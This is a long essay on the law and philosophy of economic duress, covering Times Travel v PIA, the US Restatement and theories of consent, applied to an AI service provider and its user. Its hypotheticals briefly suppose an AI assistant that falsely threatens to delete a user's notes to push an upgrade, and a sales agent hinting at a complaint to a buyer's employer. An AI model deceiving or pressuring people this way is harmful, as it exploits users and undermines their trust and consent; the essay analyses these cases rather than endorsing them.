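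On 14 September 2012, the airline gave all its British agents notice that their contracts would end on 31 October, and offered new ones. Three days later, it cut Times Travel's fortnightly allocation from 300 tickets to 60. The agency could not have survived for long on 60. One of its directors had already asked to take away a draft of the new contract to read it carefully, talk to his son, the other director, and get legal advice. The airline refused. The agency signed on 24 September. The new contract restored its ticket allocation and released the airline from any claim for past commission.

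Times Travel sued at the end of 2014. Its largest claim, for a basic commission of 9%, was worth just over £1.2 million. The trial judge held that the airline owed this commission but had genuinely believed otherwise. The airline had no real defence to most of a much smaller claim, for about £57,000 of commission on fuel surcharges. Even there, the judge did not find that the airline had acted in bad faith, and he thought people might reasonably disagree about whether it had.

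He still allowed the agency to cancel the new contract for duress. The Court of Appeal reversed his decision, and the UK Supreme Court upheld the reversal. The result was especially costly for Times Travel because it had also won at trial on a separate claim, for breach of a side agreement. When the judge told it to choose between that claim and cancelling the contract, it chose to cancel.

The airline had broken its old contract by not paying the commission, but nobody argued that this made its threat unlawful. Times Travel signed because it feared having no tickets to sell, and the airline had no duty to keep supplying them. According to the UK Supreme Court's press summary, the parties agreed that the threat had caused the agency to sign and that the agency had no reasonable alternative. The appeal was only about whether the pressure was illegitimate.

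### Lord Hodge's test and Lord Burrows's test

Lord Hodge, with whom three other judges agreed, asked whether the conduct was so reprehensible that enforcing the resulting contract would be unconscionable. He found only two situations in which English courts had given relief for lawful act duress. In one, as in *Williams v Bayley*, a party used its knowledge of a crime to apply pressure. In the other, a party already facing a legal claim used illegitimate means to manoeuvre the claimant into giving it up.

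His examples show how bad the conduct had been. In *Borrelli v Ting* (2010), the former chairman of a collapsed company used forgery and false evidence to block a scheme that would have paid for the liquidators' work. With a court deadline approaching, the liquidators promised not to sue him if he dropped his opposition. In a 2012 case about the ship *Cenk K*, the owners broke a contract by hiring the ship to someone else. They promised the original customers a substitute and full compensation, so the customers stopped looking for another ship. The owners then refused to provide the substitute unless the customers gave up their claims.

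Lord Hodge found nothing comparable in the airline's behaviour. It had used its power as a monopoly supplier, and the contract allowed it to cut the number of tickets it supplied. He accepted that the limits of lawful act duress were not fixed, but thought judges should extend the doctrine cautiously, particularly in dealings between businesses.

Lord Burrows focused on the demand. In his view, a demand that someone give up a claim is unjustified if the party making the threat deliberately created or increased the other's vulnerability and made the demand in bad faith. He used "bad faith" to mean only that the party had no defence to the claim and did not genuinely believe it had one. The cut from 300 tickets to 60 met the first condition, but Times Travel lost because it had not proved bad faith.

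The two judges reached the same result on the facts of every case they discussed, but they would have differed if some of the facts had changed:

| Facts | Lord Hodge | Lord Burrows |
|---|---|---|
| *Borrelli v Ting* | Duress | Duress |
| The *Cenk K* | Duress | Duress, assuming the owners knew they had no defence |
| *CTN*, as it happened | No duress | No duress |
| *CTN*, if Gallaher had known that CTN owed nothing | No duress | Duress |
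| *Times Travel*, as it happened | No duress | No duress |
| *Times Travel*, if the airline had known that it owed the commission | No duress | Duress |

Lord Hodge saw no difference in principle between demanding a waiver and demanding money. A monopolist may ask for £1 million for a new contract, even though nobody owes it that sum, and he saw no reason why it should not ask instead for the release of a claim worth the same amount. Lord Burrows replied that a waiver removes an existing right, so a court can judge the demand against that right, whereas a seller who names a high price is not being dishonest about what anyone owes.

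Lord Burrows has the stronger argument. A company that knowingly withholds money it owes, then refuses further business unless the creditor gives up its claim, is profiting from its own breach, unlike a seller who merely charges high prices. But his test is harder to apply, because the claimant has to prove what the other side believed, and companies often settle disputes without knowing who is right. Lord Burrows answered that courts are used to such problems, and that the more unreasonable a belief is, the more evidence a judge will want before accepting that anyone held it.

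### What later English cases have done

Later judges have kept the doctrine narrow. In *Heritage Travel v Windhorst*, a creditor said it was prepared to tell potential investors about previously confidential matters unless the debtor agreed to its terms. The debtor gave in because he feared the disclosure would ruin a planned financing deal. A&O Shearman's *Hardnosed commercial negotiation that exploits monopoly advantage not duress* quotes the judge's view that such conduct is generally "wholly legitimate". The decision suggests that even a threat to disclose information may count as ordinary bargaining when both sides are in business and the information concerns their dealings.

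In *Al Saif Group v Cable* (2022), the judge, Griffiths, had to decide whether to enforce a deed in which Mr Cable promised to pay the group about £4 million, and he rejected Cable's defence of duress. According to JD Supra, Cable proved only one of the threats he alleged, which was to bring criminal proceedings against him over an alleged scam. A threat of prosecution therefore does not automatically release the person who gives in to it from the resulting promise, despite the older cases about forged signatures.

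In the UK Supreme Court's *The Law Debenture Trust Corporation plc v Ukraine* (2023), Ukraine resisted repaying $3 billion it had borrowed from Russia in 2013. It argued that Russia had forced it to borrow through trade restrictions and threats of military force. The majority held that trade restrictions are a normal part of relations between states and could not be duress. The alleged threats of force could be duress, so that part of the defence could go to trial. Lord Carnwath disagreed with separating the two, because he thought all the threats belonged to a single course of conduct.

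Even the majority treated the economic pressure as relevant background, since it would strengthen Ukraine's case if it had made the threats of force more effective. A court could reason similarly about an AI agent that combined a lawful threat to walk away from a sale with an illegitimate hint about the buyer's employer.

### The American rules

American courts often follow the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, a summary of contract law by the judges, lawyers and academics of the American Law Institute. Under section 175(1), a contract is voidable if one party agreed because the other made an improper threat that left them no reasonable alternative.

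Section 176 divides improper threats into two groups. Those in the first are improper whether or not the resulting deal is fair. They include threats to commit a crime or a tort, to have someone prosecuted, or to bring a lawsuit in bad faith. They also include threats that breach the duty of good faith and fair dealing under an existing contract with the recipient. English law has no such general duty, so Lord Hodge found little help in that part of the Restatement.

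Other threats are improper only if the resulting exchange is unfair and one of these conditions also holds:

- The threatened act would harm the recipient without significantly benefiting the person making the threat.
- Earlier unfair dealing by that person made the threat significantly more effective.
- The threat is otherwise a "use of power for illegitimate ends".

Two of the Restatement's examples resemble problems that AI users face. In one, a regular supplier misleads a customer into expecting the usual price, so the customer does not look elsewhere until it is too late. The supplier then threatens not to sell unless the customer pays far more. The customer can void the resulting contract, but the threat would not have been improper if the supplier had merely noticed that the customer was desperate. In the other, a municipal water company uses its power for illegitimate ends by threatening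 to refuse a developer water unless he pays much more than similar customers.

American judges have nonetheless been reluctant to condemn companies that use their contractual rights. Kiener and Patterson cite *Gruver v Midas*, in which a company could lawfully end a franchise if the franchisee broke the agreement, and the court found nothing wrongful in its doing so. They also cite an Illinois decision that allowed a bank to threaten to withhold funding when the contract permitted it. The Restatement is broader than Lord Hodge's test, but a user who relied on it would still have to show more than a high price and an unpleasant email.

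### A higher price

Under either English test, the translator would probably lose if her provider simply demanded $50 a month and threatened to close her account. Lord Hodge would see a supplier using its bargaining power. Lord Burrows expressly said that a seller does not commit duress by refusing to supply goods until the buyer pays, even if the seller knows it has no existing right to the money.

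The threat to delete her notes gives her a better argument in the United States. Deletion would hurt her and save the provider almost nothing, so it meets the first of the three conditions. But she would also have to show that the exchange was unfair. That would be difficult if every customer pays $50, particularly since she still values the assistant at more than its price. Unfairness would be easier to show if the provider charged new customers $20 and had worked out from her reliance on the notes that she would pay more. She would then resemble the developer who needed water, although a water company has no competitors and an AI provider usually does.

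Her position would improve further if the provider had misled her. Suppose its support staff told her in May that her price would not change that year, so she dropped her plan to move to a rival. In June, when she had a large job due, the provider demanded $50. This closely resembles the Restatement's example of the regular supplier. In England, the false assurance would resemble the one in the *Cenk K*, but the shipowners there used theirs to escape a legal claim. An English judge would have to extend the doctrine to cover a demand about price, and Lord Hodge advised caution about extending it.

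### Consent to a new use of data

Suppose the provider wants to train its models on the translator's correspondence and says it will close her account unless she agrees. Under English contract law, this is another condition for future business and probably legitimate. Data protection law could protect her better. In Britain and the European Union, consent to the use of personal data is valid only if it is freely given, and making a service conditional on unnecessary data use suggests that it was not. The contract could therefore bind the translator even if the provider lacked a lawful basis for using the data.

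The wording of the provider's request could also matter. Instead of honestly saying that it needs a new permission, the provider might ask her to "confirm" that her old terms already allowed training, knowing that they did not. It would then be dishonestly asserting an existing right, which is the kind of bad faith that concerned Lord Burrows. He would still have asked how vulnerable she was and whether the provider had exploited her vulnerability. Lord Hodge would have required something worse than the false assertion and the threat to stop supplying her.

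An American court could ask whether the provider acted in good faith when it used a power to amend its terms. It might find the fairness of the exchange hard to judge, because her letters have no obvious market price. They matter to her partly because they contain her clients' secrets, while to the provider they may be a tiny addition to a vast collection. That imbalance helps her if carrying out the threat to end her account would not significantly benefit the provider, but it does not show that the exchange was unfair.

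### A waiver of a legal claim

A demand for a waiver is closest to *Times Travel*. Suppose the translator's agent paid a fraudulent $4,000 invoice without the approval the provider had promised to require. When she asks for her money back, the provider cuts the agent's monthly allowance by four-fifths, as its terms permit, and offers to restore it if she gives up her claim.

Lord Hodge would consider the cut as legitimate as the reduction in airline tickets, at least if she was using the agent for business. Lord Burrows would consider it a deliberate increase in her vulnerability, and the outcome would then depend on whether the provider knew that it had no defence. She might win the case with an internal message admitting the fault. What the provider knew would be hard to determine if an AI system handled the complaint and no employee had formed a belief about it.

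She could meet Lord Hodge's test if a few facts were different. The provider might promise a full refund and tell her she needn't move her work elsewhere, then wait until the day before her deadline and demand a waiver in return for access. The owners of the *Cenk K* behaved in much the same way.

In the United States, much would depend on what the provider gave the translator in exchange for her waiver. Kiener and Patterson describe *Bennett v Coors*, in which an employer offered workers severance pay if they released their legal claims. The court treated this as standard business practice. They contrast it with *Totem Marine v Alyeska*, in which a company withheld payment from a contractor it knew was in financial trouble, which the company had helped cause. The contractor accepted $97,500 for bills of at least $260,000, and the Alaska Supreme Court held that such facts could amount to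 duress. If the translator received a year of free service, her case would look more like the severance pay. If she got back only the access she had been paying for, it would be closer to the contractor's.

### How narrow the doctrine should be

The main argument for a narrow doctrine is that people need to be free to refuse to deal. If a provider risked a lawsuit whenever it told users to pay more or leave, it might close an unprofitable service without offering them the choice. Courts also cannot easily rank owners' reasons for refusing. In the New Zealand case of *Dold v Murphy* (2020), a man with 6.2% of a tourism company refused to join a lucrative sale until his two partners each promised him an extra 2 million Australian dollars. The court thought him opportunistic but upheld the deal because he owned his shares and did not have to sell them.

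Treating lawful threats as duress can also make the law less certain, because judges must decide which threats are too harsh and businesses may not be able to predict the answer. Some English academics have therefore argued for abolishing lawful act duress, and an appeal court in New South Wales has rejected it, leaving victims to rely on undue influence and unconscionability. *Lawful Act Economic Duress*, a briefing by the law firm Travers Smith, predicted that companies would find the narrow English decision reassuring. Lord Hodge added that Parliament is better placed than judges to control monopolies, because competition law already contains detailed rules about what a powerful company may do.

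Hausfeld's *Supreme Court curtails the scope of economic duress* (2021) calls the decision clear but says that many will find it "disappointingly conservative". Hausfeld had acted for a parliamentary group that intervened in the case, so it was not neutral, but its disappointment has some basis. A doctrine that depends heavily on whether a threat is lawful favours whoever writes the contract, as a baseline of contractual rights does. Times Travel's contract let the airline cut its supply of tickets and end its business with a month's notice.

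The narrow approach also provides less certainty than its defenders suggest. Lord Burrows complained that words such as "reprehensible" and "unconscionable" would leave businesses uncertain. Other judges and scholars have proposed different tests. In 2018, Lord Justice Leggatt suggested adapting the law of blackmail. A threat to do something lawful would be illegitimate if the demand had no reasonable grounds and reasonable, honest people would not consider the threat a proper way to reinforce it. Lord Burrows rejected this as too uncertain, though it is not obviously vaguer than Lord Hodge's test.

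The arguments for restraint are strongest when a provider asks for more money, because a judge who set aside the new price would need some idea of a fair one. They are weaker when a provider demands a waiver, because a court can decide whether the provider owed the translator $4,000 without deciding what an AI assistant should cost. A provider that expects to win that dispute also has little need to threaten her account.

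## Why duress spoils consent

The judges in *Times Travel* disagreed about which lawful threats are illegitimate, but none of them doubted that someone who gives in to an illegitimate threat can escape the contract. The reason for that rule is not obvious, since the victim usually knew what she was agreeing to. Lawyers and philosophers have explained the rule by her broken will, her fear, the way someone altered her options, and the conduct of whoever pressed her. All these explanations apply to a robbery, but they give different results when an AI system applies the pressure, because some require only a victim, while others require someone who did wrong and now wants to enforce the deal.

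### The overborne will

Judges used to explain duress by saying that the victim had not chosen freely, an explanation lawyers call the theory of the overborne will. Kiener and Patterson cite *Hartsville Oil Mill v United States* (1926), in which the US Supreme Court suggested that a party could escape a contract by proving that oppressive conduct had deprived it of free will. In *Pao On*, the Privy Council called duress a "coercion of the will".

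Patrick Atiyah, an English contract scholar, criticized the theory that duress overrides the victim's will in 1982. "Duress is not inconsistent with act and will," he wrote. A pedestrian who hands her wallet to a gunman weighs the wallet against her life and makes a sensible decision. The gunman relies on her ability to make that choice. A more serious threat gives her a stronger reason to agree, so the theory is least able to explain the clearest cases of duress.

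The theory that duress removes the victim's will gives the wrong legal result, too. If a gunman removed his victim's will, her agreement would be void, but contracts made under duress are normally only voidable.

Atiyah thought courts should ask which threats people may make, and when a victim may reopen a question she seemed to settle by giving in. This view is now common in England. *Chapter 8 in essence*, a summary of a contract law textbook, bases duress on the blameworthy conduct of whoever applied the pressure, not on the victim's will.

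Kiener and Patterson, following Alan Wertheimer, argue that even if a victim's will was free, having nothing worth choosing is not enough to invalidate her consent. Nobody wants to have cancer, but a patient who has it wants to be able to authorise chemotherapy. If desperation made her consent invalid, she would lose the treatment as well as her health. They also cite *Zuckerman v Metropolitan Museum of Art* (2018), in which a court refused to undo the sale of a painting. The owners had sold it under terrible outside pressure, but the party they were suing had not caused it. For the same reason, dependence on an AI assistant does not by itself release a user from a contract.

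### Felt pressure

*Why does duress undermine consent?* (Dougherty 2019) gives two cases that count against the idea that duress spoils consent because it frightens people. A man called Uncool wants to get into the VIP area of a nightclub that is short of money. In *Boycott*, he tells the owner that unless she lets him in, he will stop coming, which would cost the club $1,000 in profit. In *Slander*, he tells her that unless she lets him in, he will spread false rumours, which would also cost it $1,000. The owner lets him in both times.

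Her loss, reasoning and alarm can be the same in both cases. Yet Dougherty considers her consent valid in *Boycott* and invalid in *Slander*, and most people would probably agree. Kiener and Patterson apply the same judgment to contracts. They accept that felt pressure may be part of duress, but it cannot be what distinguishes a hard bargain from a voidable one.

The owner would probably feel worse about the slander, but this does not support the fear theory. She would feel worse only because she already thinks slander is wrong, so her resentment cannot explain why it is wrong.

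Duress may not require fear. Kafco, the basketware importer, and Loral, the radar manufacturer, were companies and had no feelings, though their managers presumably did. Suppose Kafco had left its deliveries to an AI agent, which compared the costs and accepted the haulier's new price in a second. Nobody would have felt any pressure before the deal was done, but it would be strange to let the haulier keep the extra money for that reason.

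### A complaint about the incentives

Dougherty offers his own explanation. Consent normally answers a complaint. You cannot object that a hairdresser cut your hair if you asked him to. But if he threatened you with the scissors, you have a separate complaint about how he got you to agree, and this stops him from relying on your agreement. Under what Dougherty calls the Complaint Principle, consent is normally invalid when three conditions hold:

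- The person consents only because someone is imposing a penalty on refusal.
- The person has a legitimate complaint against someone attaching that penalty to refusal.
- The complaint is about how the penalty changes the person's incentives.

The last condition excludes wrongs that have nothing to do with the choice. Suppose Uncool once promised the club owner never to threaten her, even legitimately, and then threatens the boycott. He has wronged her, but Dougherty thinks her consent stands, because her complaint is about the broken promise and not about the prospect of losing a customer.

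Duress can invalidate consent even when nobody is trying to manipulate the victim. In *Warning*, a man knows that he will lose his temper and smash a woman's glasses if she does not let him pinch her, and he tells her so out of concern for her. In *Reputation*, he tells her nothing, but she lets him pinch her because a reliable friend has told her that he smashes the glasses of people who refuse. Dougherty considers her consent invalid in both cases.

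*Reputation* matters for AI systems because it involves no proposal. Suppose users of an assistant accurately report that people who decline the paid plan tend to find their files missing, and a new user reads this and pays. She has much the same complaint as if the system had threatened her, even though it made no threat and perhaps no engineer intended the pattern.

A person who consents under pressure still needs someone to complain about. Dougherty deals only with penalties that someone imposes, and leaves open whether pressure from social structures can count. He is also writing about permission, such as consent to a haircut, so applying his principle to contracts, which create new duties, takes a further step. That step seems short when the complaint is that someone extracted the agreement.

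The person who applies the pressure need not be the one who receives the consent. In one of Dougherty's examples, a bully will smash a woman's vase unless a bystander smashes her teapot, so she asks the bystander to do it. Her request is valid because the bystander cannot stop the bully and, given the threat, she wants him to break the teapot. In another example, the bully will smash her glasses unless she *asks* a stranger to pinch her. The request alone saves the glasses, so a stranger who knows this and pinches her anyway does so without valid consent.

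Suppose a car buyer pays a deposit after the seller's AI agent hints at a complaint to her employer. If the seller learns about the hint before he completes the sale, he can tell his agent to withdraw it, so he cannot compare himself to the helpless bystander.

The Complaint Principle's weakness is that it depends on knowing which complaints are legitimate. Dougherty describes a blackmailer who has a politician's racist email and threatens to publish it unless the politician undresses for him. Publishing the email would be permissible, even useful. The politician plainly has a legitimate complaint about the demand, but Dougherty admits that he cannot explain why.

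### Losing the standing to enforce a contract

Kiener and Patterson think they can. Wertheimer distinguishes the morality of actions from the morality of proposals. On this distinction, Uncool's slander is wrong in itself, while the blackmailer does wrong by making his proposal. In *Shasta Water Co. v Croke* (1954), a creditor threatened to have a debtor prosecuted over an unrelated matter unless he agreed to pay. The court refused to enforce the agreement and said it would make no difference if he owed the money.

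To cover both kinds of case, Kiener and Patterson shift attention from the victim to the party who wants to enforce the contract. They take the idea from Samuel Pufendorf, a seventeenth-century German jurist, who wrote that some wrongdoing makes a person unfit to acquire a right. They compare this to a police officer who tortures a suspect into confessing. We don't need to examine the suspect's state of mind to see that the officer cannot use the confession. They call their theory contextual disqualification and argue for it from five premises.

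When a provider claims a contractual right by billing the translator, it demands that she pay the provider and holds her to account if she does not. This goes further than reporting that she has a duty. The philosopher Stephen Darwall calls such demands "second-personal" and argues that making them requires a particular authority over the person addressed.

The sale of debts is a weak objection to this. A collection agency that buys an unpaid bill may never have dealt with the customer, but it generally gets no better claim than the provider had, so the original relationship still matters. A more serious objection is that many people think courts enforce contracts because it helps trade. They can explain duress without mentioning authority, since enforcing contracts made at gunpoint would encourage more people to make such threats.

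The next premise is that this authority depends on how the claimant obtained the agreement. Kiener and Patterson hold that he must have treated the other person, in practice, as someone who can weigh reasons and decide for herself. He cannot use her as a tool and then hold her responsible as an equal. That seems right about threats, but they go further and require him to help her decide, not just respect her decision. Providers sign up millions of people through identical screens, and few read the terms. If each contract required active help with the decision, most of these contracts would be in doubt. A duty not to subvert her decision is more plausible, and it is enough for a theory of duress.

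On their account, someone who applies improper pressure therefore loses this authority or never gains it. Kiener and Patterson say he has a "disability", the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld's term for the lack of a legal power. Austin Instrument could have asked for a high price when it first negotiated with Loral. But once Loral depended on its deliveries, Austin could no longer gain a right to more money by threatening to stop them.

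This part of the argument needs a limit like the one Dougherty drew. Uncool shows the club owner little respect when he breaks his promise by threatening a boycott. If any breach of the norms for seeking consent disqualified him, her consent would be invalid too. Kiener and Patterson presumably mean to count only breaches that affect why the victim agreed, but they would have to say so.

Their fourth premise is that the victim may either invoke the disqualification and escape the contract or waive it and keep the contract, much as someone can forgive a friend and continue the friendship. This explains well why such contracts are voidable, which the theory of the overborne will could not. But Kiener and Patterson add that she can escape only if she had no adequate legal remedy when she gave in. If she could have gone to court and did not, both sides have failed in their responsibilities, and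 the law should help neither.

That condition does not fit well with the rest of the theory. If the victim has already paid, a court that helps neither side leaves the money where it is. But if she has not paid and the other party sues her, a court that enforces the contract is helping him. He was unfit to claim the right when he made the threat, and her failure to hire a lawyer does not change that. There may be good practical reasons to expect people to protect themselves, but they are separate from disqualification.

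Finally, Kiener and Patterson argue that the standards for both sides depend on the relationship:

| Relationship | Pressure that disqualifies | Self-protection expected of the other party |
|---|---|---|
| Business with business | Only serious misconduct, such as creating distress in order to exploit it | High |
| Employer and employee | Using the employee's need for the job to extract unrelated concessions | Depends on the employee's position |
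| Business and consumer | High-pressure tactics and use of the consumer's lack of expertise | Very low |
| Trustee and beneficiary | Even mild pressure in the trustee's own interest | Low, even for the sophisticated |

An AI service can fit more than one row of the table. The translator uses her assistant for work, but she buys it on a consumer's terms and lets it handle confidential letters as a trusted employee would. The standard could reasonably change with what the assistant is doing. A price-rise notice is ordinary trade, but when a system that has read all her mail advises her on which plan she needs, its position is closer to the trustee's. The table also describes what the law should be more than what it is. Kiener and Patterson suggest that even a take-it-or-leave-it offer may disqualify a business that deals with consumers, but courts routinely enforce contracts on such terms.

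The theory depends mostly on these standards. Kiener and Patterson complain that the English test based on blackmail only moves the problem to the question of what is reasonable, but their own theory moves it to the norms for obtaining consent. They improve on the test by giving reasons for those norms, based on the purpose of each relationship and the weaknesses of the people in it, but the reasons do not always settle a case. In *Times Travel*, the airline cut the agency's supply of tickets while withholding commission it owed. To many people that would look like creating distress in order to exploit it, yet all five judges upheld the contract.

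### The power to enforce a threat

The philosopher Scott Anderson focuses more on how someone becomes able to make a serious threat. *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion* (Anderson, 2010) argues that most philosophers since Nozick have treated coercion as pressure on a choice, while an older tradition treated it as the use of power to control what people can do, whether or not they cooperate. Anderson considers a locked cell a model example of coercion, although the pressure view excludes it because the prisoner has no choice to make.

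The power to enforce also explains why threats work. Anderson imagines that Smith demands $50 from Jones and threatens to smash Jones's car with a sledgehammer if he refuses. Jones has less reason to take this seriously if he can lock the car in a garage, hit back, or call the police. Smith also has little reason to smash the car once Jones has refused, since doing so will not get him the $50. His threat is credible mainly if he is much stronger than Jones or has a reputation to keep up. Even a bluffer depends on real power, since people believe a robber with a fake gun because other robbers have had real ones.

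The same questions help with the translator's case. If she has copied her notes, she can ignore the threat to delete them. If she hasn't, she could lose two years of work, while the provider could lose a subscription. The threat is also more credible when software automatically closes every unpaid account at midnight than when it depends on a manager, who might hesitate to carry it out against a good customer.

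Anderson thinks a monopolist can coerce people by refusing to trade if it controls something they need for most of what they do, such as food, housing, banking or medical care. He does not think every refusal to trade is coercive, since people can usually go elsewhere. He mentions exclusion from banking and credit as a fairly new form of this power. An AI agent that handled someone's payments, prescriptions and correspondence might give its provider similar power, at least over a user who could not do these tasks without it.

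This approach is less useful for deciding which contracts to undo. In an earlier article, *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* (2008), Anderson compares a gunman who threatens a pedestrian with a police officer who threatens the gunman to stop him. Both use the same technique, and he wants a concept of coercion that covers both without first deciding who is in the right. That makes sense in political philosophy, where people ask what entitles a state to use force. But a judge in a contract case must decide who is in the right, and Anderson accepts that contractual duress depends on legal norms.

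In *Slander*, Uncool has no general power over the club owner and can threaten her only with a false story, so Anderson might not call the threat coercion at all. She should still be able to escape any deal she made because of the threat. Anderson's approach is better at explaining why control over access deserves suspicion before anyone abuses it.

### Whether the law needs the concept

Wright (2022) argues in *How to Do Away with Coercion in the Law* that courts should stop using the concept of coercion. Wright, an American law professor, surveyed its use in cases about crimes, confessions, school prayer and federal grants, and found no definition that was both clear and useful.

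Wright argues that judges face a dilemma. They can define coercion by its effect on the will, or by how much worse the threatened outcome is, but then they have to draw an arbitrary line. They also end up making odd statements, such as the US Supreme Court's finding in a 1937 federal tax case that Alabama had acted "of her unfettered will". Or they can define coercion by rights and fairness, but then they must work out what justice requires before they can say whether anyone was coerced. Wright thinks that once they have done that, they have little reason to go on to ask about coercion.

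The attack on the theory that duress overbears the will is convincing, and Atiyah had already made much the same case about contracts, but the rest of the argument is less so. *Coercion: The Wrong and the Bad* (Garnett, 2018) adapts two cases from Wertheimer in which a customer urgently needs medicine and pays a pharmacist $50 for it. One pharmacist runs a private shop and charges a fair price. The other works for the public and has a duty to supply the medicine free. Only the second customer should get his money back.

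Violating a right does not always undo an agreement. Uncool violates the club owner's right when he breaks his promise not to threaten her, but her consent still stands. So although Wright could say that this customer simply had a right to free medicine, and that talk of coercion adds nothing, courts still need a way to identify the wrongs that produced an agreement by changing the consequences of refusal. They could call that category something other than duress, but they would still have to define it.

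Garnett also argues that coercion can be bad for someone without wronging them. In one example, a person deeply in love gives up a religious community because their partner will otherwise leave. The partner has a right to leave, but it is still bad for the person to live so much under someone else's will. The translator may be in this position if she pays $50 under a valid contract to a company that can raise the price again next year. That is a reason for lawmakers to make it easier for customers to leave such a company, but it does not give a judge grounds to cancel her contract.

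### When nobody intended the pressure

Suppose the translator's assistant, which the provider has set up to increase subscriptions, tells her that her notes will disappear tonight unless she moves to the $50 plan. No employee wrote the message or knew about it. She believes it, as most people would, and pays.

If duress depends on her will or her fear, it makes no difference that a machine wrote the message. She faced the same choice and felt the same distress as if a manager had written it. But these theories cover pressure from a machine only because they ignore the source of the pressure altogether, so they don't easily explain why a flood that threatened her notes would not also release her from the contract.

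Dougherty's theory is also mainly about her choice. It requires someone to be imposing a penalty, but not that anyone meant to manipulate her. If the provider's servers really would delete the notes, the provider is imposing a penalty. If the assistant invented the deletion, there was no penalty, only a false belief in one. Dougherty suggests that consent obtained by a bluff is invalid too. His provisional view is that a reasonable but mistaken belief in a penalty is enough to invalidate consent, even if the person receiving the consent did nothing to cause the belief. His later book, *Consent under Duress*, discusses merely apparent duress at greater length.

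On Kiener and Patterson's theory, the assistant never had any standing to lose, because the provider, not the assistant, is a party to the contract and is claiming $50. They apply a single standard to companies and individuals, and it concerns how one party acts towards the other, not human psychology. The provider could therefore be disqualified without a guilty mind if the assistant's message counts as the provider's way of obtaining her consent, which is partly a question of legal attribution.

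What the provider's managers do next might also disqualify the provider. If the translator shows them the message and they still insist on the $50, they are knowingly relying on an agreement that a false threat produced. Kiener and Patterson write mainly about how a party obtains consent, so this argument extends their theory a little, but it fits their idea that nobody can treat a person as a tool and then hold her to account as an equal.

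Anderson treats coercion as something an agent does intentionally, so he might not call a message coercive if nobody planned it. But the message was believable only because the provider could delete the notes, and the provider had built up that power on purpose.

The party claiming the right may be someone other than the provider. In the car sale, the car's owner wants the buyer's money. On a theory of standing, the buyer's case therefore depends on whether the owner may hold her to the deal, even though he never saw the hint about her employer and knows far less than the provider about why his agent made it.

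## No reasonable alternative, and proof that the pressure worked

Someone who proves that pressure was illegitimate must usually also show that she had no reasonable alternative to giving in, and that the pressure caused her to agree. The parties in *Times Travel* did not dispute either point, but the provider of an AI service probably would. It could list the rival assistants she might have used, and argue that she liked the product and would have renewed anyway.

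### What courts count as an alternative

The most obvious alternative is to buy from another supplier. *Duress by Threat* (2016), a chapter of an online textbook, gives the example of a supplier who threatens to hold up a shipment unless the buyer pays more than the contract price. The buyer cannot claim duress if she could get identical goods from someone else. Loral, the radar manufacturer, had a strong case on this point because it had asked its other approved suppliers for gear parts before it gave in to Austin.

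A lawsuit can also be an alternative, and Kiener and Patterson collect American decisions that went each way. In *Campbell Soup v Desatnick* (1999), a man who had lost his job claimed he had signed an agreement under duress. The court answered that he could have refused to sign and sued if he thought his dismissal broke employment law. In *Rich & Whillock v Ashton Development* (1984), a developer threatened not to pay a contractor it knew was in financial difficulty, and the contractor accepted a reduced payment. In theory the contractor could have sued too, but a firm that has to pay its bills this month can't wait two years for a judgment, and the California Court of Appeal held that the contractor had no reasonable alternative.

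Some judges give weight to whether the party claiming duress could have got legal advice. In *Radon Construction v Land Endeavor* (2019), that party could have consulted a lawyer before signing but chose not to, which the court took as a sign that the party might have had alternatives. This reasoning works only where a lawyer could have found an alternative. A lawyer could have told Loral that Austin was breaking its contract, but could not have supplied the gear parts.

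Whether an alternative is reasonable depends largely on how much time the party has to use it. In *Hampton Island v HAOP* (2010), a Georgia court thought that the party claiming duress could have negotiated further, gone to court or looked for other finance, all of which can take weeks. If a provider gives the translator thirty days' notice of a price rise, she has time to try three rivals and take advice. If the notice arrives at nine in the evening and expires at midnight, she has almost no time to use those rivals, even though they still exist.

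A claim of duress fails if the person had a reasonable alternative, but the lack of one is not enough to prove duress. For example, a cancer patient with no good alternative to chemotherapy can still consent to it. If it were enough, the most useful products would be the riskiest to sell, because their buyers have no reasonable alternative.

Kiener and Patterson connect the requirement of no reasonable alternative with Alan Wertheimer's view that a victim of coercion must have been *entitled* to give in. On his view, she was not entitled to give in if she could have protected herself by ordinary means.

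### The Emergency Supplier

Kiener and Patterson nevertheless think judges are wrong to require that refusal would have been unreasonable. In their Emergency Supplier case, a specialised machine part fails while a manufacturer is working on a government contract. Its regular supplier has a replacement, but sees the urgency and demands five times the usual price. The manufacturer has no time to sue or find another seller. Paying would cripple it, and missing the deadline would do about as much damage, so it could reasonably choose either. Kiener and Patterson still consider it coerced.

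They draw on two measures from the American philosopher Joel Feinberg:

- **Coercive pressure** is the cost of refusing minus the cost of complying.
- **Coercive burden** is the cost of refusing plus the cost of complying.

To compute them for a robbery, suppose the wallet holds $200 and, for the sake of arithmetic, the victim's life is worth $10 million. For the supplier, suppose the part normally costs $100,000, paying would add $400,000, and missing the deadline would cost $450,000.

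| Case | Cost of complying | Cost of refusing | Coercive pressure | Coercive burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robbery | $200 | $10,000,000 | $9,999,800 | $10,000,200 |
| Emergency Supplier | $400,000 | $450,000 | $50,000 | $850,000 |

The pedestrian would be foolish to refuse. The manufacturer might sensibly refuse, but it loses a great deal either way.

Pressure is an odd test for duress because it falls as the demand rises. If the supplier had asked for only three times the usual price, paying would have cost the manufacturer an extra $200,000, and the pressure would have been $250,000. A judge who looked only at pressure would conclude that the supplier's actual, higher demand left the manufacturer freer to refuse.

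So Kiener and Patterson are right that the reasonableness of refusing is a poor measure. But courts can keep the requirement that the victim had no reasonable alternative if they count an alternative as reasonable only when it would have spared the victim most of the harm. Missing the deadline would have spared the manufacturer almost none of it. Kiener and Patterson also say it is unclear how far courts are committed to the version of the requirement that the paper criticises.

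The case is less convincing as an example of duress, because a heavy burden does not show that anyone has wronged the person who bears it. Kiener and Patterson call the supplier's behaviour "paradigmatically coercive", but the supplier did not break the machine and had not promised to sell at the old price. An English judge who followed *Times Travel* would probably treat the supplier as a seller using its bargaining power. The American Restatement gives an example of a regular supplier who raises the price, but that supplier's conduct is improper only because it had misled the customer.

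The burden also depends on the baseline, while the pressure does not. The translator is $30 a month better off if she pays the new price of $50 and $10 better off if she leaves without her notes. Subtracting each figure from the baseline gives the cost of each choice:

| Baseline, in dollars a month | Cost of paying | Cost of leaving | Coercive pressure | Coercive burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant continues at $20 (60) | 30 | 50 | 20 | 80 |
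| She leaves with a copy of her notes (35) | 5 | 25 | 20 | 30 |
| The provider stops dealing with her today (10) | −20 | 0 | 20 | −20 |

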